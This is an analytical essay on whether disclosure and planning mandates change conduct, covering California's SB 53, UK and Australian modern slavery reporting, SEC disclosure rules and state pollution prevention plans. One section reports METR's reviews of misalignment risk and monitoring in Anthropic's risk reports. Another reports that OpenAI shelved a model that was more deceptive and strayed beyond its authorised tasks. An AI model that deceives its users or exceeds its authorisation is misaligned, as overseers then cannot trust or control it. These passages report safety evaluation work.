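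SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also sets a lower bar for harm than some companies had chosen. Its thresholds are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats such as the destabilisation of global systems and leaves California's definition to the compliance framework. A law that lists topics and defines the risk can therefore extend what companies must discuss without specifying what they must do about it.

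### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company's framework is easier to judge when an outsider can examine how the company applies it. METR has done this for Anthropic twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, using some material that Anthropic had not made public. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

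METR's second review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), assessed the risk that a model might pursue goals its developer never intended. In its August report, Anthropic had rated this risk "low" as of July, up from "very low". METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give its models the right goals.

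This offers limited reassurance, because a model that can't do catastrophic damage poses little risk whether or not the safeguards work, and that inability has to be shown again for each more capable model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring only the published report would have rated the monitoring too highly.

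SB 53 had little to do with the reviews, since it does not require a company to show an outside reviewer its full risk assessment. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. In February, the company wrote that its models did not yet require an external review and that it was running pilots. It had begun publishing detailed reports of this kind before the California law took effect, starting with one on its safeguards in May 2025.

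The law may have made the reports easier to produce. Williams and Freund note that the information in them appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require companies to send to regulators. A company that must collect the evidence anyway needs less extra work to publish it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives Anthropic a legal reason to be careful about what it publishes. The law plausibly contributed in these ways, but publishing the reports and opening them to METR went beyond what California required.

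### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Giving up a planned release is more convincing than a written commitment to safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

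It appears that a policy led to a test with a standard, and that the company acted on the result at some disadvantage to itself. OpenAI (November 2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This is the company's own account, but cancelling a launch just to support it would be expensive.

The law's role is harder to determine. OpenAI was under more legal pressure that September than ever. California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission had just gained the power to fine AI developers. Releasing another model that ignored the limits of its tasks would have been reckless then. If the law influenced the decision, the threat of liability for harm probably mattered at least as much as the duty to have a framework.

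OpenAI also had good reasons unrelated to regulators for not releasing the model. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, and a second public incident would have badly damaged the company's reputation. The model failed a standard that OpenAI had set for itself. SB 53 sets no minimum for alignment, so a company with a lower standard could have released the same model and still complied, provided that it followed its own framework. The EU's code comes closer to requiring OpenAI's decision, because a signatory may not release a model whose risk it judges unacceptable, although the signatory also sets the criteria for that judgment.

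Present evidence therefore doesn't show whether a legal mandate contributed to the decision. An internal record could settle the question if it showed that staff had cited a legal duty, or that OpenAI had tightened its alignment standard to comply with one. The public may never see such a record. SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but not when it shelves one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but without the shelved model's test results, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the company fixed.

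## Modern slavery statements in the United Kingdom and Australia

California relies partly on outsiders to notice when an AI developer's published documents don't match its conduct. A 2015 law in the United Kingdom requires large companies to report each year on slavery and forced labour in their supply chains, and the government has relied almost entirely on outside readers to notice such mismatches. Australia passed a similar law in 2018 but required companies to cover specific topics. In 2026, both governments announced plans to go beyond reporting.

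### What section 54 requires

Section 54 of the UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* requires certain businesses to publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. It applies to companies and partnerships, wherever they are based, that do business in the UK, supply goods or services, and have a turnover of at least £36 million. A company's board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it prominently from its homepage.

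The statement "may include" information on:

- the company's structure, business and supply chains
- its policies on slavery and trafficking
- its due diligence, meaning the checks it carries out
- where the risks are, and what it does to assess and manage them
- how effective its efforts are, by whatever measures it considers appropriate
- staff training

Section 54 of the UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* lists topics that a company's statement "may" cover, so the topics are optional. A company can even comply by stating that it has taken no steps against modern slavery. The government's explanatory notes to the Act confirm that section 54 doesn't require a company to do anything beyond preparing the statement.

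Section 54 therefore comes close to a mandate that leaves the contents unspecified, although it requires a report rather than a policy. Unlike an AI developer's safety framework, a modern slavery statement mainly describes the past year. This matters for enforcement because a company can publish a statement without committing itself to anything for the next year.

### How readers were supposed to enforce the law

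According to Hsin and Pietropaoli's *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*, lawmakers expected the statements to let consumers and campaigners hold big businesses to account. Official guidance quoted in UNODC's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act* gave investors the same role. No public body was responsible for monitoring compliance.

Suppose a clothing retailer buys from a factory that confiscates its workers' passports. For the retailer's statement to help those workers, the retailer has to investigate the factory and report what it finds. Shoppers, investors or campaigners then have to read the statement and respond strongly enough to make acting worthwhile for the retailer, and the retailer needs enough influence over the factory to get the passports returned.

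The home secretary asked three parliamentarians to review the act, and their *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 second interim report* (Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss, 2019) found several weaknesses in this chain. Outsiders struggled to work out which companies had to publish, because the government had no list and the act didn't define "carrying on a business" in the UK. For reports on the gender pay gap, by contrast, officials had built a list of employers from business data and written to each one. Two charities ran separate collections of modern slavery statements, which confused users. Companies didn't have to disclose how far down their supply chains they had looked, so a retailer could stop at its direct suppliers. Consumers often didn't know that they were supposed to play a part.

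Even a diligent reader can draw the wrong conclusion from these statements. One retailer might interview workers at its suppliers' factories and report 20 cases of forced labour, while a competitor only asks suppliers to sign a code of conduct and reports none. The first retailer has done more, but its statement looks worse. Companies told the reviewers they worried about disclosing information that could expose them to lawsuits.

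The UK government later set up its own registry, where companies can voluntarily upload their statements. By December 2024 it held more than 16,200 statements and received an average of 22,500 searches a month, according to *Government response to House of Lords, Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee*. These figures don't show who searches the registry or whether any company changed its conduct as a result.

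The only formal sanction is an injunction, a court order that the government can seek against a company that fails to publish a statement. A company that defied the order could face an unlimited fine. But the government told the House of Lords committee in 2024 that it had never sought an injunction, because of the cost to taxpayers and the difficulty of assessing compliance under the current law. Even an injunction might achieve little, since the company could obey it by publishing a statement that it had taken no steps.

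### What the reviews found

The final report of the *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act* (Field, Butler-Sloss and Miller, 2019) estimates that around 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. It adds that some others treated the duty as a "tick-box exercise". The 40% figure comes from a Home Office announcement and is best taken as a rough estimate, because the government had no list of the companies covered.

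Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO welcomes Independent Review recommendations to strengthen Modern Slavery Act* gives figures from the campaign group FLEX for better-known companies. In 2017, 43% of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock market, failed to comply. Only 58% of the top 100 government contractors complied. Public pressure should work best on large listed companies, because investors and journalists watch them closely. If more than four in ten were still breaking such an undemanding law after two years, that pressure was weak. The 43% figure may exaggerate the problem, though, if it counts companies that published a statement but missed a formality such as the director's signature.

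The reviewers thought section 54 had raised awareness of slavery in supply chains, and some companies told them they now trained new front-line staff to recognise it. Field goes further in the foreword, crediting the act with "thousands of large businesses taking action". The review's terms of reference state only that thousands of companies had published statements, which is easier to verify. The review relied mainly on consultation with businesses, campaigners and public bodies, so it can't show how many companies would have acted without the law.

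Five years later, the House of Lords committee reached similar conclusions, which the government's response reproduces. It found the statements inconsistent and said the lack of required content made it difficult to hold companies accountable. The committee wrote that there were many ways to enforce the law, but "the current approach of no enforcement is not one of them". It added that most care providers don't have to report, although the care sector has a known problem with exploitation.

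*Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a 2026 brief from BIICL, a London legal research institute, summarises the research on section 54. It reports that the section has had little effect on corporate transparency, because companies mostly publish poor statements or none. It attributes this at least partly to the statements' optional content and the lack of sanctions.

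These assessments are about documents, and it is much harder to find out whether any workers benefited. The number of potential victims identified in the UK rose from 3,266 in 2015 to 6,993 in 2018, but this can't be used to judge section 54. Much of the increase came from children exploited by British drug gangs, and a rise can reflect better detection by the authorities rather than more victims. The count also leaves out workers in factories abroad.

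A better test would compare factories that supply British companies just above the £36 million threshold with factories that supply companies just below it, following both groups from before 2015. If worker interviews or inspections showed forced labour falling faster in the first group, the reporting duty would be a plausible cause. Such a study would be expensive, and many factories supply companies on both sides of the threshold.

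The duty could also have helped workers even if nobody outside the company read the statements. A director who has to sign a statement may ask the purchasing department what it knows about the company's suppliers, and a manager who wants to investigate them may find it easier to get a budget. But because a company can report that it took no steps, a director can sign without asking anything.

### Australia's compulsory topics

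Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 took effect on 1 January 2019. It applies to organisations that are based or do business in Australia and have yearly revenue of at least A$100 million. The federal government must also report. Statements go on a free public register, so readers don't have to search company websites for them.

The main difference between the Australian and UK acts is that Australia's makes the topics compulsory. A statement must describe the organisation's structure, operations and supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what the organisation does about those risks, and how it assesses whether its actions work. An organisation cannot comply by simply declaring that it has taken no steps. However, the Australian act began without financial penalties for organisations that failed to report or left out a topic.

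Compulsory topics rule out a blank statement and make it easier to compare companies. They do much less to make a statement informative. A clothing retailer could write:

- We buy clothes from suppliers in several Asian countries.
- Some of these suppliers may be at risk of using forced labour.
- We ask all suppliers to sign our code of conduct.
- We review this process every year.

These four invented sentences touch on each of the main topics, but a reader still doesn't know whether anyone from the retailer has visited a factory. A more informative statement might say that the retailer interviewed 300 workers at 12 of its 40 factories, found that 45 had paid illegal fees to get their jobs, and made the suppliers repay them. Either statement would satisfy the topic list, but with the second, an investor could ask about the other 28 factories, and a union could check with the workers whether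 they were repaid.

Field and colleagues thought the Australian act went "much further" than section 54 and recommended that the UK make its own six topics compulsory. They wrote this in January 2019, the month the Australian act took effect, so they could judge only its text. John McMillan's official review of the act's first three years, published in 2023, found no hard evidence that it had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery, and recommended adding penalties and a duty to carry out due diligence. Three years is a short time to change global supply chains, so his finding doesn't prove that the act failed, but it doesn't support the idea that compulsory topics are enough.

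Comparing the two countries is also an imperfect test of whether a topic list improves statements. The Australian act differs from the British one in its register and revenue threshold as well as its topics, and Australian companies could learn from three years of British statements, so any of these could explain better statements in Australia. Many multinationals report in both countries, so a stricter Australian rule could improve their British statements too.

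American government contracting already had firmer rules, which Field and colleagues describe as an often-cited example of best practice. A company with more than $500,000 of work or supplies from outside the US must have a plan to prevent trafficking. The plan must include a way for workers to report abuse, a recruitment and wage plan, and procedures for monitoring violations. The rules also ban contractors from charging workers recruitment fees or confiscating their passports. Contractors must certify each year that they have carried out the plan, and give government auditors reasonable access to their facilities and staff. Off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt.

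This approach sets minimum content for the plan and backs it with prohibitions. A worker who has paid a recruitment fee knows that the contractor or its agent has broken a rule, even without reading the plan. The plan still has some legal value of its own, because officials may treat a violation more leniently if the contractor was following it.

### Guidance, a new bill and mandatory due diligence

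The British government first tried to improve statements through guidance. In March 2018 it revised its guidance to say it expected companies to cover all six topics, although the law still used the word "may". The 2025 version, the UK Government's *Transparency in supply chains*, advises companies on writing a high-quality statement and encourages them to follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. It is meant to inspire a "race to the top". This may help a company that wants to do better, but a company that reports that it has taken no steps still complies with the law.

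The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which the government introduced in June 2026, would change the law itself. It reached the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

| | UK act (2015) | Australian act (2018) | UK bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with turnover of £36 million or more | Organisations with revenue of A$100 million or more, and the federal government | The same companies as now, plus public authorities |
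| Topics | Six, all optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Option of reporting no action | Yes | No express option | Yes, with reasons |
| Government register | Voluntary | Compulsory | Ministers could make it compulsory |
| Financial penalty | None, unless a company defies an injunction | None at first | Up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher |

Under the UK bill, companies that took no action would have to give reasons (Osborne Clarke, *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses*, 2026). For several topics, a company could still report that it had done nothing (Linklaters, *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties*). Giving reasons is more embarrassing than leaving the subject out, and it gives investors something to question. But a company could simply say that it considers its risk to be low.

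The maximum penalty for a company with a turnover of £5 billion would be £50 million, far more than it costs to write a statement, so the bill should greatly reduce the number of companies that publish nothing. The bill also requires statements to be accurate, which makes false claims riskier but does little about vague ones. BIICL therefore expects more organisations to publish but doubts that the quality of statements will improve significantly. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026) welcomes the changes but argues that they need to go further because the UK is becoming a "dumping ground" for goods made with forced labour.

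The government soon accepted much of this criticism, though it had still supported voluntary due diligence in December 2024. On 4 November 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told Parliament in *Responsible Business Conduct* that the UK's approach was "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". He said the government would require companies with a turnover above £350 million to identify, assess and address human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. A regulator could order goods made with forced labour off the market in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland will apply the EU's ban.

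The new duty would be management-based regulation that requires companies to act on the risks they find. It would leave a large gap, because a company with a turnover of £200 million would have to publish a statement but would not have to do any due diligence. As Reynolds describes it, the regulator could use its power to withdraw goods only if it found forced labour and the company had also failed in its due diligence. A company that had made all the required checks could therefore keep selling the goods, so the duty's effect would depend heavily on how demanding those checks are. The government has promised to legislate when parliamentary time allows.

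In July 2026, Australia announced two planned changes to its modern slavery laws, which So (2026) describes in *Legislative reform to punish companies failing to prevent modern slavery*. The government plans to make it a crime for a company with more than A$100 million in revenue to fail to prevent modern slavery in its international supply chains. A company could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable preventive steps. The government also plans civil penalties for breaches of the existing reporting duties, which the act has lacked since it took effect.

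The Australian offence would apply to many more companies than the British due diligence duty, and slavery in the supply chain would be a legal risk even for a company with an excellent statement. But prosecutors would need evidence from factories and farms in other countries, which is hard to get. Michele O'Neil, president of Australia's main union body, said the offence would have limits if only the police could enforce it. Unions want a civil right to bring complaints against companies, which would give some outside readers a legal remedy as well as the power to complain in public.

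## Ethics codes, cybersecurity and AI in US company filings

The UK's 2026 bill would require a company that does nothing about modern slavery to explain why. Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US public companies tell investors, has similarly required each company to disclose whether it has an ethics code for its top executives and, if not, why not. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule doesn't require a company with no safeguards to explain why it has none. The SEC has no disclosure rule specifically about AI.

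### Have an ethics code or explain why not

Congress created the ethics code rule in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The US Code's *Code of ethics for senior financial officers* (2014) requires a company to disclose whether it has adopted a code for its senior financial officers and, if not, why. The SEC (2003) extended the rule to chief executives, reasoning that a company would hold them to at least the same standards as the finance officers below them.

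A company does not have to adopt a code. It could report that it has none because its board thinks the law is enough. But that is awkward to tell investors, and a code takes little effort to write, so most companies will find it easier to adopt one. The rule's effect on adoption is hard to measure because many companies already had codes. Federal sentencing guidelines had encouraged this by offering leniency to convicted companies that could show their codes were effective.

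A document counts as a code of ethics under the rule only if its standards are reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote:

- honest conduct, including the ethical handling of conflicts of interest
- full, accurate and understandable public reports
- compliance with the law
- prompt internal reporting of violations to a person named in the code
- accountability for following the code

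The SEC's rule on ethics codes is a disclosure rule with a list of topics attached. Some commenters wanted the SEC to add specific subjects, such as executives' personal investments in companies going public. The SEC refused, writing that codes "do, and should, vary from company to company", and let each company decide its own provisions, compliance procedures and penalties.

The rule is stricter about exceptions. Enron had an ethics code, but its board waived the conflict-of-interest provisions so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. The SEC now requires a company that grants a senior executive such a waiver to disclose it and name the executive within four business days.

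The duty also covers an "implicit waiver", which occurs when a company fails to act within a reasonable time on a serious breach that an executive officer knows about. If a finance chief breaks the code by giving a contract to a relative's firm, and the chief executive finds out but does nothing for months, the company must disclose that it let the breach pass. Few other laws on written policies require an organisation to report that it failed to enforce its policy. The weakness is that the people who ignored the breach would also have to announce it. A vague code makes disclosure easier to avoid, because it is hard to show that anyone has departed from an instruction to "act with integrity".

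### Shared sentences and the effect on conduct

The SEC was only partly right to expect that codes would vary. Researchers collected the codes of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in the first half of 2008, along with codes from a sample of small firms. They found that many sentences appeared in more than one company's code, and a few codes were essentially identical. The evidence suggested that smaller firms were under pressure to conform.

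The researchers accepted that legal text often has to repeat standard wording, but argued that a company's statement of its values should be more original. Copying is only indirect evidence of a weak code, though. A ban on giving contracts to relatives works just as well if another company wrote it first. Copied values are more worrying, because the company's directors may never have discussed them.

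Companies have since changed how they write about ethics. A study of 350 S&P 500 firms by James Otteson, Timothy Loughran and Bill McDonald found that corporate governance had become increasingly moral, "or at least moralized", according to Mendoza College of Business. A company can add moral language to its code without changing how it treats an executive who breaks it.

Research on misconduct at work suggests that an ethics code does little by itself. One statistical model that included a code along with factors such as communication and leadership explained 30.4% of the variation in unethical behaviour, but the code alone explained very little. This fits the finding that the wording of school wellness policies predicted only a small part of what schools did. Neither result proves that better communication or leadership reduces misconduct, since a company with honest managers may do well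 on both for other reasons.

### Cybersecurity processes, "if any"

Since 2023, the SEC has required companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and how their board and management oversee those risks. The rule, known as Item 106, first applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*.

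Mayer Brown's *Reporting Cybersecurity Under New Rules* quotes the rule, which requires a company to describe its processes, "if any". A company with no processes therefore has nothing to describe and need not give a reason. The SEC originally proposed the wording "policies and procedures" but changed it to "processes", partly to avoid disclosures that could help hackers. The change also meant that a company without a written policy did not have to say so.

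Protecting operational details is a good reason to limit what companies must disclose, but the limit also allows filings that reveal almost nothing. A company could write, "We regularly assess cybersecurity risks, consult outside experts and report to our audit committee." This invented sentence would be true of both a company that tests its defences every week and one that hires a consultant once a year.

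Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of the first filings under the rule in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), using software to measure how long, repetitive and specific each disclosure was. They found that quality varied mainly with a company's size, financial performance, auditor, exposure to cyberattacks and lawsuits, and the practices of similar companies. The Harvard forum's survey of the S&P 100 also found significant variation among the largest companies.

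The link to similar companies' practices suggests that some companies follow one another's example, as small firms seem to have done with ethics codes. But like the scores for AI safety frameworks, these measures cover only what companies write, not what they do, and a large company may write a more specific disclosure simply because it has more lawyers. Researchers would have to compare these disclosures with later breaches or independent security tests to find out whether the rule improved security.

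The law firm Mayer Brown used generative AI to produce a template from a large sample of the filings. The firm warned that the template was no substitute for a disclosure tailored to the company. The template makes it easier to produce a plausible disclosure without examining the company's defences. It doesn't show that the filings were empty, since some similarity is inevitable when every company answers the same questions.

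### The campaign to shrink the rule

In January 2026, the SEC began seeking comments on reforming Regulation S-K, the main set of rules on what companies must disclose, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. In response, five banking and financial trade associations asked the SEC in April to repeal Item 106 and the separate requirement to report serious cyber incidents. They argued that Item 106 gives one risk too much weight by singling it out, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same changes for foreign companies that report to the SEC.

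If the SEC keeps the requirements, the associations want it to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. This protection could make disclosures more informative, because a company could say that it plans to encrypt all customer data by next June without risking a lawsuit if the work runs late. But it could also protect a company that announces the plan and makes little effort to carry it out.

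Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining Item 106. According to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, he would also delete the requirement for companies to disclose whether they have an insider trading policy, because the deletion would not change their underlying legal obligations or liability. Insider trading would remain illegal, but without the disclosure investors would find it harder to tell which companies have a policy to prevent it.

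The review had reached executive pay by November, when the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose less about it, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Item 106 still appeared to be in force in early December.

### SolarWinds and the risk of being specific

In December 2020, SolarWinds, a Texas software company, learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network management software. Customers who installed the updates included US government agencies. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The longest-lasting part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its security practices to customers.

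In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let those based on the Security Statement proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, he found that the SEC had adequately alleged that the statement was misleading, because it presented the company's password policy and access controls as strong while internal messages and presentations suggested otherwise. He dismissed claims over non-specific statements in the company's blogs and podcasts as "corporate puffery", meaning promotional talk too general to support a fraud claim.

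Suppose one company writes, "Every employee account requires a 12-character password and a second login step," and another writes, "We take password security seriously." An internal audit at each finds that a fifth of accounts require neither. An outsider could use the audit to prove the first company's statement false, while the second company, with the same poor security, has said very little that a court could call false. The AI developer in the earlier example, choosing between a precise and a vague promise, has the same incentive to be vague. In SolarWinds, a judge applied a similar distinction to real statements.

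The ruling did not establish that SolarWinds had misled anyone, because at that stage the judge had to decide only whether the SEC's allegations, if true, could support a case. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the SEC would still have had to prove that the company and Brown deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. That would have been difficult because Brown had not drafted the statement, and SolarWinds had published it for customers almost a year before selling shares to the public.

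SolarWinds asked the judge in April 2025 to decide the case without a trial. In July, the parties told the court they had reached a settlement, subject to the commissioners' approval. Instead, the SEC dropped the case on 20 November with prejudice, which means it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the agency did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

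The dismissal reduced the immediate pressure on security officers, but it did not undo the judge's reasoning, and investors can still bring their own lawsuits. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder suit over the attack. A cautious lawyer could still reasonably advise a company to remove details from its website.

Some companies may not follow that advice, for two reasons. As with AI developers, business customers may prefer a supplier whose promises they can check. A company can also reduce its legal risk by making its specific statements true, which is what the law is meant to encourage. But fixing the passwords on thousands of accounts costs more than deleting a paragraph. A company could also give the details privately to customers who ask, which would satisfy them but leave investors and the public with less information.

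### What companies must disclose about AI

A company doesn't have to tell the SEC whether it has an AI policy, but it must disclose AI's effects on its business if they are material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. The table compares this with the other rules.

| Subject | What a company must disclose | What it must say if it has nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics code | Whether it has one for its top executives | That it has none, and why |
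| Insider trading policy | Whether it has one | That it has none, and why |
| Cybersecurity | Its processes for managing material risks, "if any" | No reason required |
| AI policy | Nothing specific | Nothing, unless the subject is otherwise material |

Materiality depends on what matters to investors, which may differ from what matters to the people a system harms. Suppose a hospital chain with $10 billion in annual revenue uses a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to 30 patients, and the chain settles their claims for $3 million. That is 0.03% of a year's revenue, so the company may conclude that it has nothing to report. A rule about testing the chatbot would probably have helped the patients more than a disclosure rule.

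### What the advisory committee proposed

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the commission, recommended guidance on AI disclosure. The members voted 14 to 2 in favour, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the three parts. A company would:

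- define what it means by "artificial intelligence"
- disclose how its board oversees the use of AI, if it does
- report how it uses AI and what the material effects are, separately for internal operations and for products or customers

Internal effects would include job cuts, retraining and cybersecurity risks. To cover effects on customers, an airline might explain how AI influences its fares. The committee suggested fitting these disclosures into existing rules and giving companies up to a year to prepare.

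The proposal would have left companies a lot of freedom. One suggested approach was to let each company write its own definition of AI, so an airline that counted only chatbots could leave out the software that sets its fares. The proposal would not have required companies to disclose whether they have an AI policy or to adopt any particular safeguard. It would still have made it easier to see which boards had taken responsibility for AI, because companies could no longer have stayed silent.

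Crowell & Moring also reports S&P 500 figures that the committee cited from another source. The figures cover disclosure, not the quality of oversight.

| Measure | Share of S&P 500 companies |
|---|---|
| Regard AI as a material risk | 60% |
| Provide AI-related disclosures | 40% |
| Disclose information about board oversight of AI | 15% |

If these figures are comparable, at least 45% of the companies consider AI a material risk without telling investors how their boards oversee it. Oddly, more companies regard AI as a material risk than disclose anything about it, although companies normally disclose material risks in their filings. The figures may use different definitions or come from different years, so 45% is only a rough estimate.

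The counts also don't show how much of the text is generic. A sentence like "AI may expose us to legal and reputational harm" can count as a disclosure, as can an account of which system failed and what the company changed. The 15% figure would include both a board that reviews every major AI system and one that added a line about AI to a committee's duties. The figures don't show how many companies have an AI policy either, because a company can have one without mentioning it to investors.

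### Why the SEC declined

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) that the existing rules were enough because they already cover AI's material effects on a company's financial results, risks and business model. He said the SEC should not write detailed requirements for every "new thing". General rules still work when the technology changes, but they let each company decide for itself what is material, which makes comparison harder.

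Commissioner Hester Peirce objected on different grounds in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes* (2025), arguing that asking a company to disclose board oversight, even with the words "if any", could push it to create a "superfluous AI oversight function". She thinks SEC disclosure rules should not be used to shape corporate behaviour. She also argued that the SEC has no authority to require immaterial disclosures unless Congress directs it to, and that companies' disclosures may differ because the companies use AI differently.

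Peirce's concern is plausible, because the ethics code rule relies on the same pressure. A company may well set up an AI committee mainly to have something to report, which would be symbolic compliance. But such a committee can still ask useful questions later, and a company that saw no need for one could say that it had none. Her point about the SEC's role is stronger than her point about the effect, because Congress had decided that the pressure was worthwhile for ethics codes but has given the SEC no similar instruction on AI.

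One committee member who voted against the proposal told Law360 that it was heading in "the exact opposite direction as the Commission", according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). Atkins still favoured general principles over checklists when he discussed AI at a March 2026 meeting of federal financial regulators, described in Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). By early December 2026, the SEC did not appear to have issued the guidance.

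### False claims about AI

The SEC can still penalize companies for misleading statements they choose to make about AI. Exaggerating how much a product relies on AI is known as AI washing, and the SEC has brought several cases over it. In March 2024, the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 after the SEC found that it had falsely claimed to use clients' data in AI models that guided its investments. SEC Chair Atkins has since cited such cases approvingly, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach to AI*.

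These cases deter companies from lying about AI but don't require them to manage its risks. If a company says nothing about how it tests its chatbot, the SEC has no statement to disprove. Similarly, the claims that survived in SolarWinds depended on the company's Security Statement.

Saying nothing about AI is riskier when AI affects a company's finances. Investors sued Reddit, alleging that it had played down the damage AI was doing to its business. According to The D&O Diary, the disruption came from Google's use of AI, not Reddit's own. The committee's proposal would not clearly have covered this disruption, because it concerned companies' own use of AI. The D&O Diary recommends that companies also disclose material effects from AI that their competitors, customers and suppliers use.

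## Pollution prevention plans in US states

Factories' toxic pollution is easier to check than companies' cybersecurity, where disclosures give investors little evidence of whether the defences work. Since the late 1980s, American manufacturers above a certain size have had to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release, and the federal government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Economists could use these figures to study what happened to pollution when some states began requiring factories to write pollution prevention plans. Releases fell faster at plants that were required to write plans. This is the strongest evidence that a planning mandate can change outcomes, although some of the fall may reflect how plants reported their releases or what else those states were doing.

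### What a Massachusetts plant has to do

The state laws require a plant to review how it uses toxic chemicals and to set its own goals and procedures for reducing them. Coglianese and Nash counted 14 states with such laws by 2006. The best-known example, the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, is still in force.

The act applies to companies that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. They must write a plan, report on each chemical every year and pay an annual fee, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *Chemical Legislation in Massachusetts*. The plan must trace what each chemical costs and where it ends up. The company must then consider several ways to use less, such as switching to a safer chemical, changing the production process or reformulating the product, according to *Developing TUR Plans* by the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, which the act created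 at a state university. The plan must assess whether each option is technically feasible and what it would cost.

Suppose a furniture factory spends $60,000 a year on solvent-based varnish. The purchasing manager has never considered a water-based varnish because it would cost $80,000. But the solvent also costs the factory $50,000 a year in ventilation, waste disposal and state fees, which other departments pay. When the factory adds up these costs for its plan, it finds that the water-based varnish would be $30,000 a year cheaper. The main purpose of the planning is to find savings like this.

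The company sends the state a summary showing past and projected use of each chemical, adjusted for how much the plant produces. Without that adjustment, a drop in production could look like progress in reducing chemical use. If a plant's solvent use falls from 100,000 to 90,000 pounds while its output falls from 1 million parts to 800,000, it is using 12.5% more solvent per part.

A senior manager and a certified toxics use reduction planner must both sign the plan. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 12*, planners qualify through either two years' relevant experience or a course and an exam. More than 1,000 people have qualified, according to TURI's *Professionals*. Planners can develop plans as well as certify them, so the planner's signature is more a check on competence than an independent audit. The full plan stays at the factory, where the state environment department can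 ask to see it.

Companies must update the plan after two years. The Massachusetts Legislature later relaxed this requirement slightly by letting companies that have completed one plan and two updates choose among several types of plan. This change makes sense if companies find the easiest savings in their first reviews and less in later ones.

The state also offers manufacturers free, confidential help on site, according to MassDEP, its environment department. Without confidentiality, a manager might not invite an official into the plant, since anything the official saw could lead to a fine.

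Companies don't have to carry out their plans, so a company could study ten possible changes, give reasons for rejecting them all and still comply. The act sets a reduction goal for the whole state but no targets for individual plants.

### Comparing plants with and without a mandate

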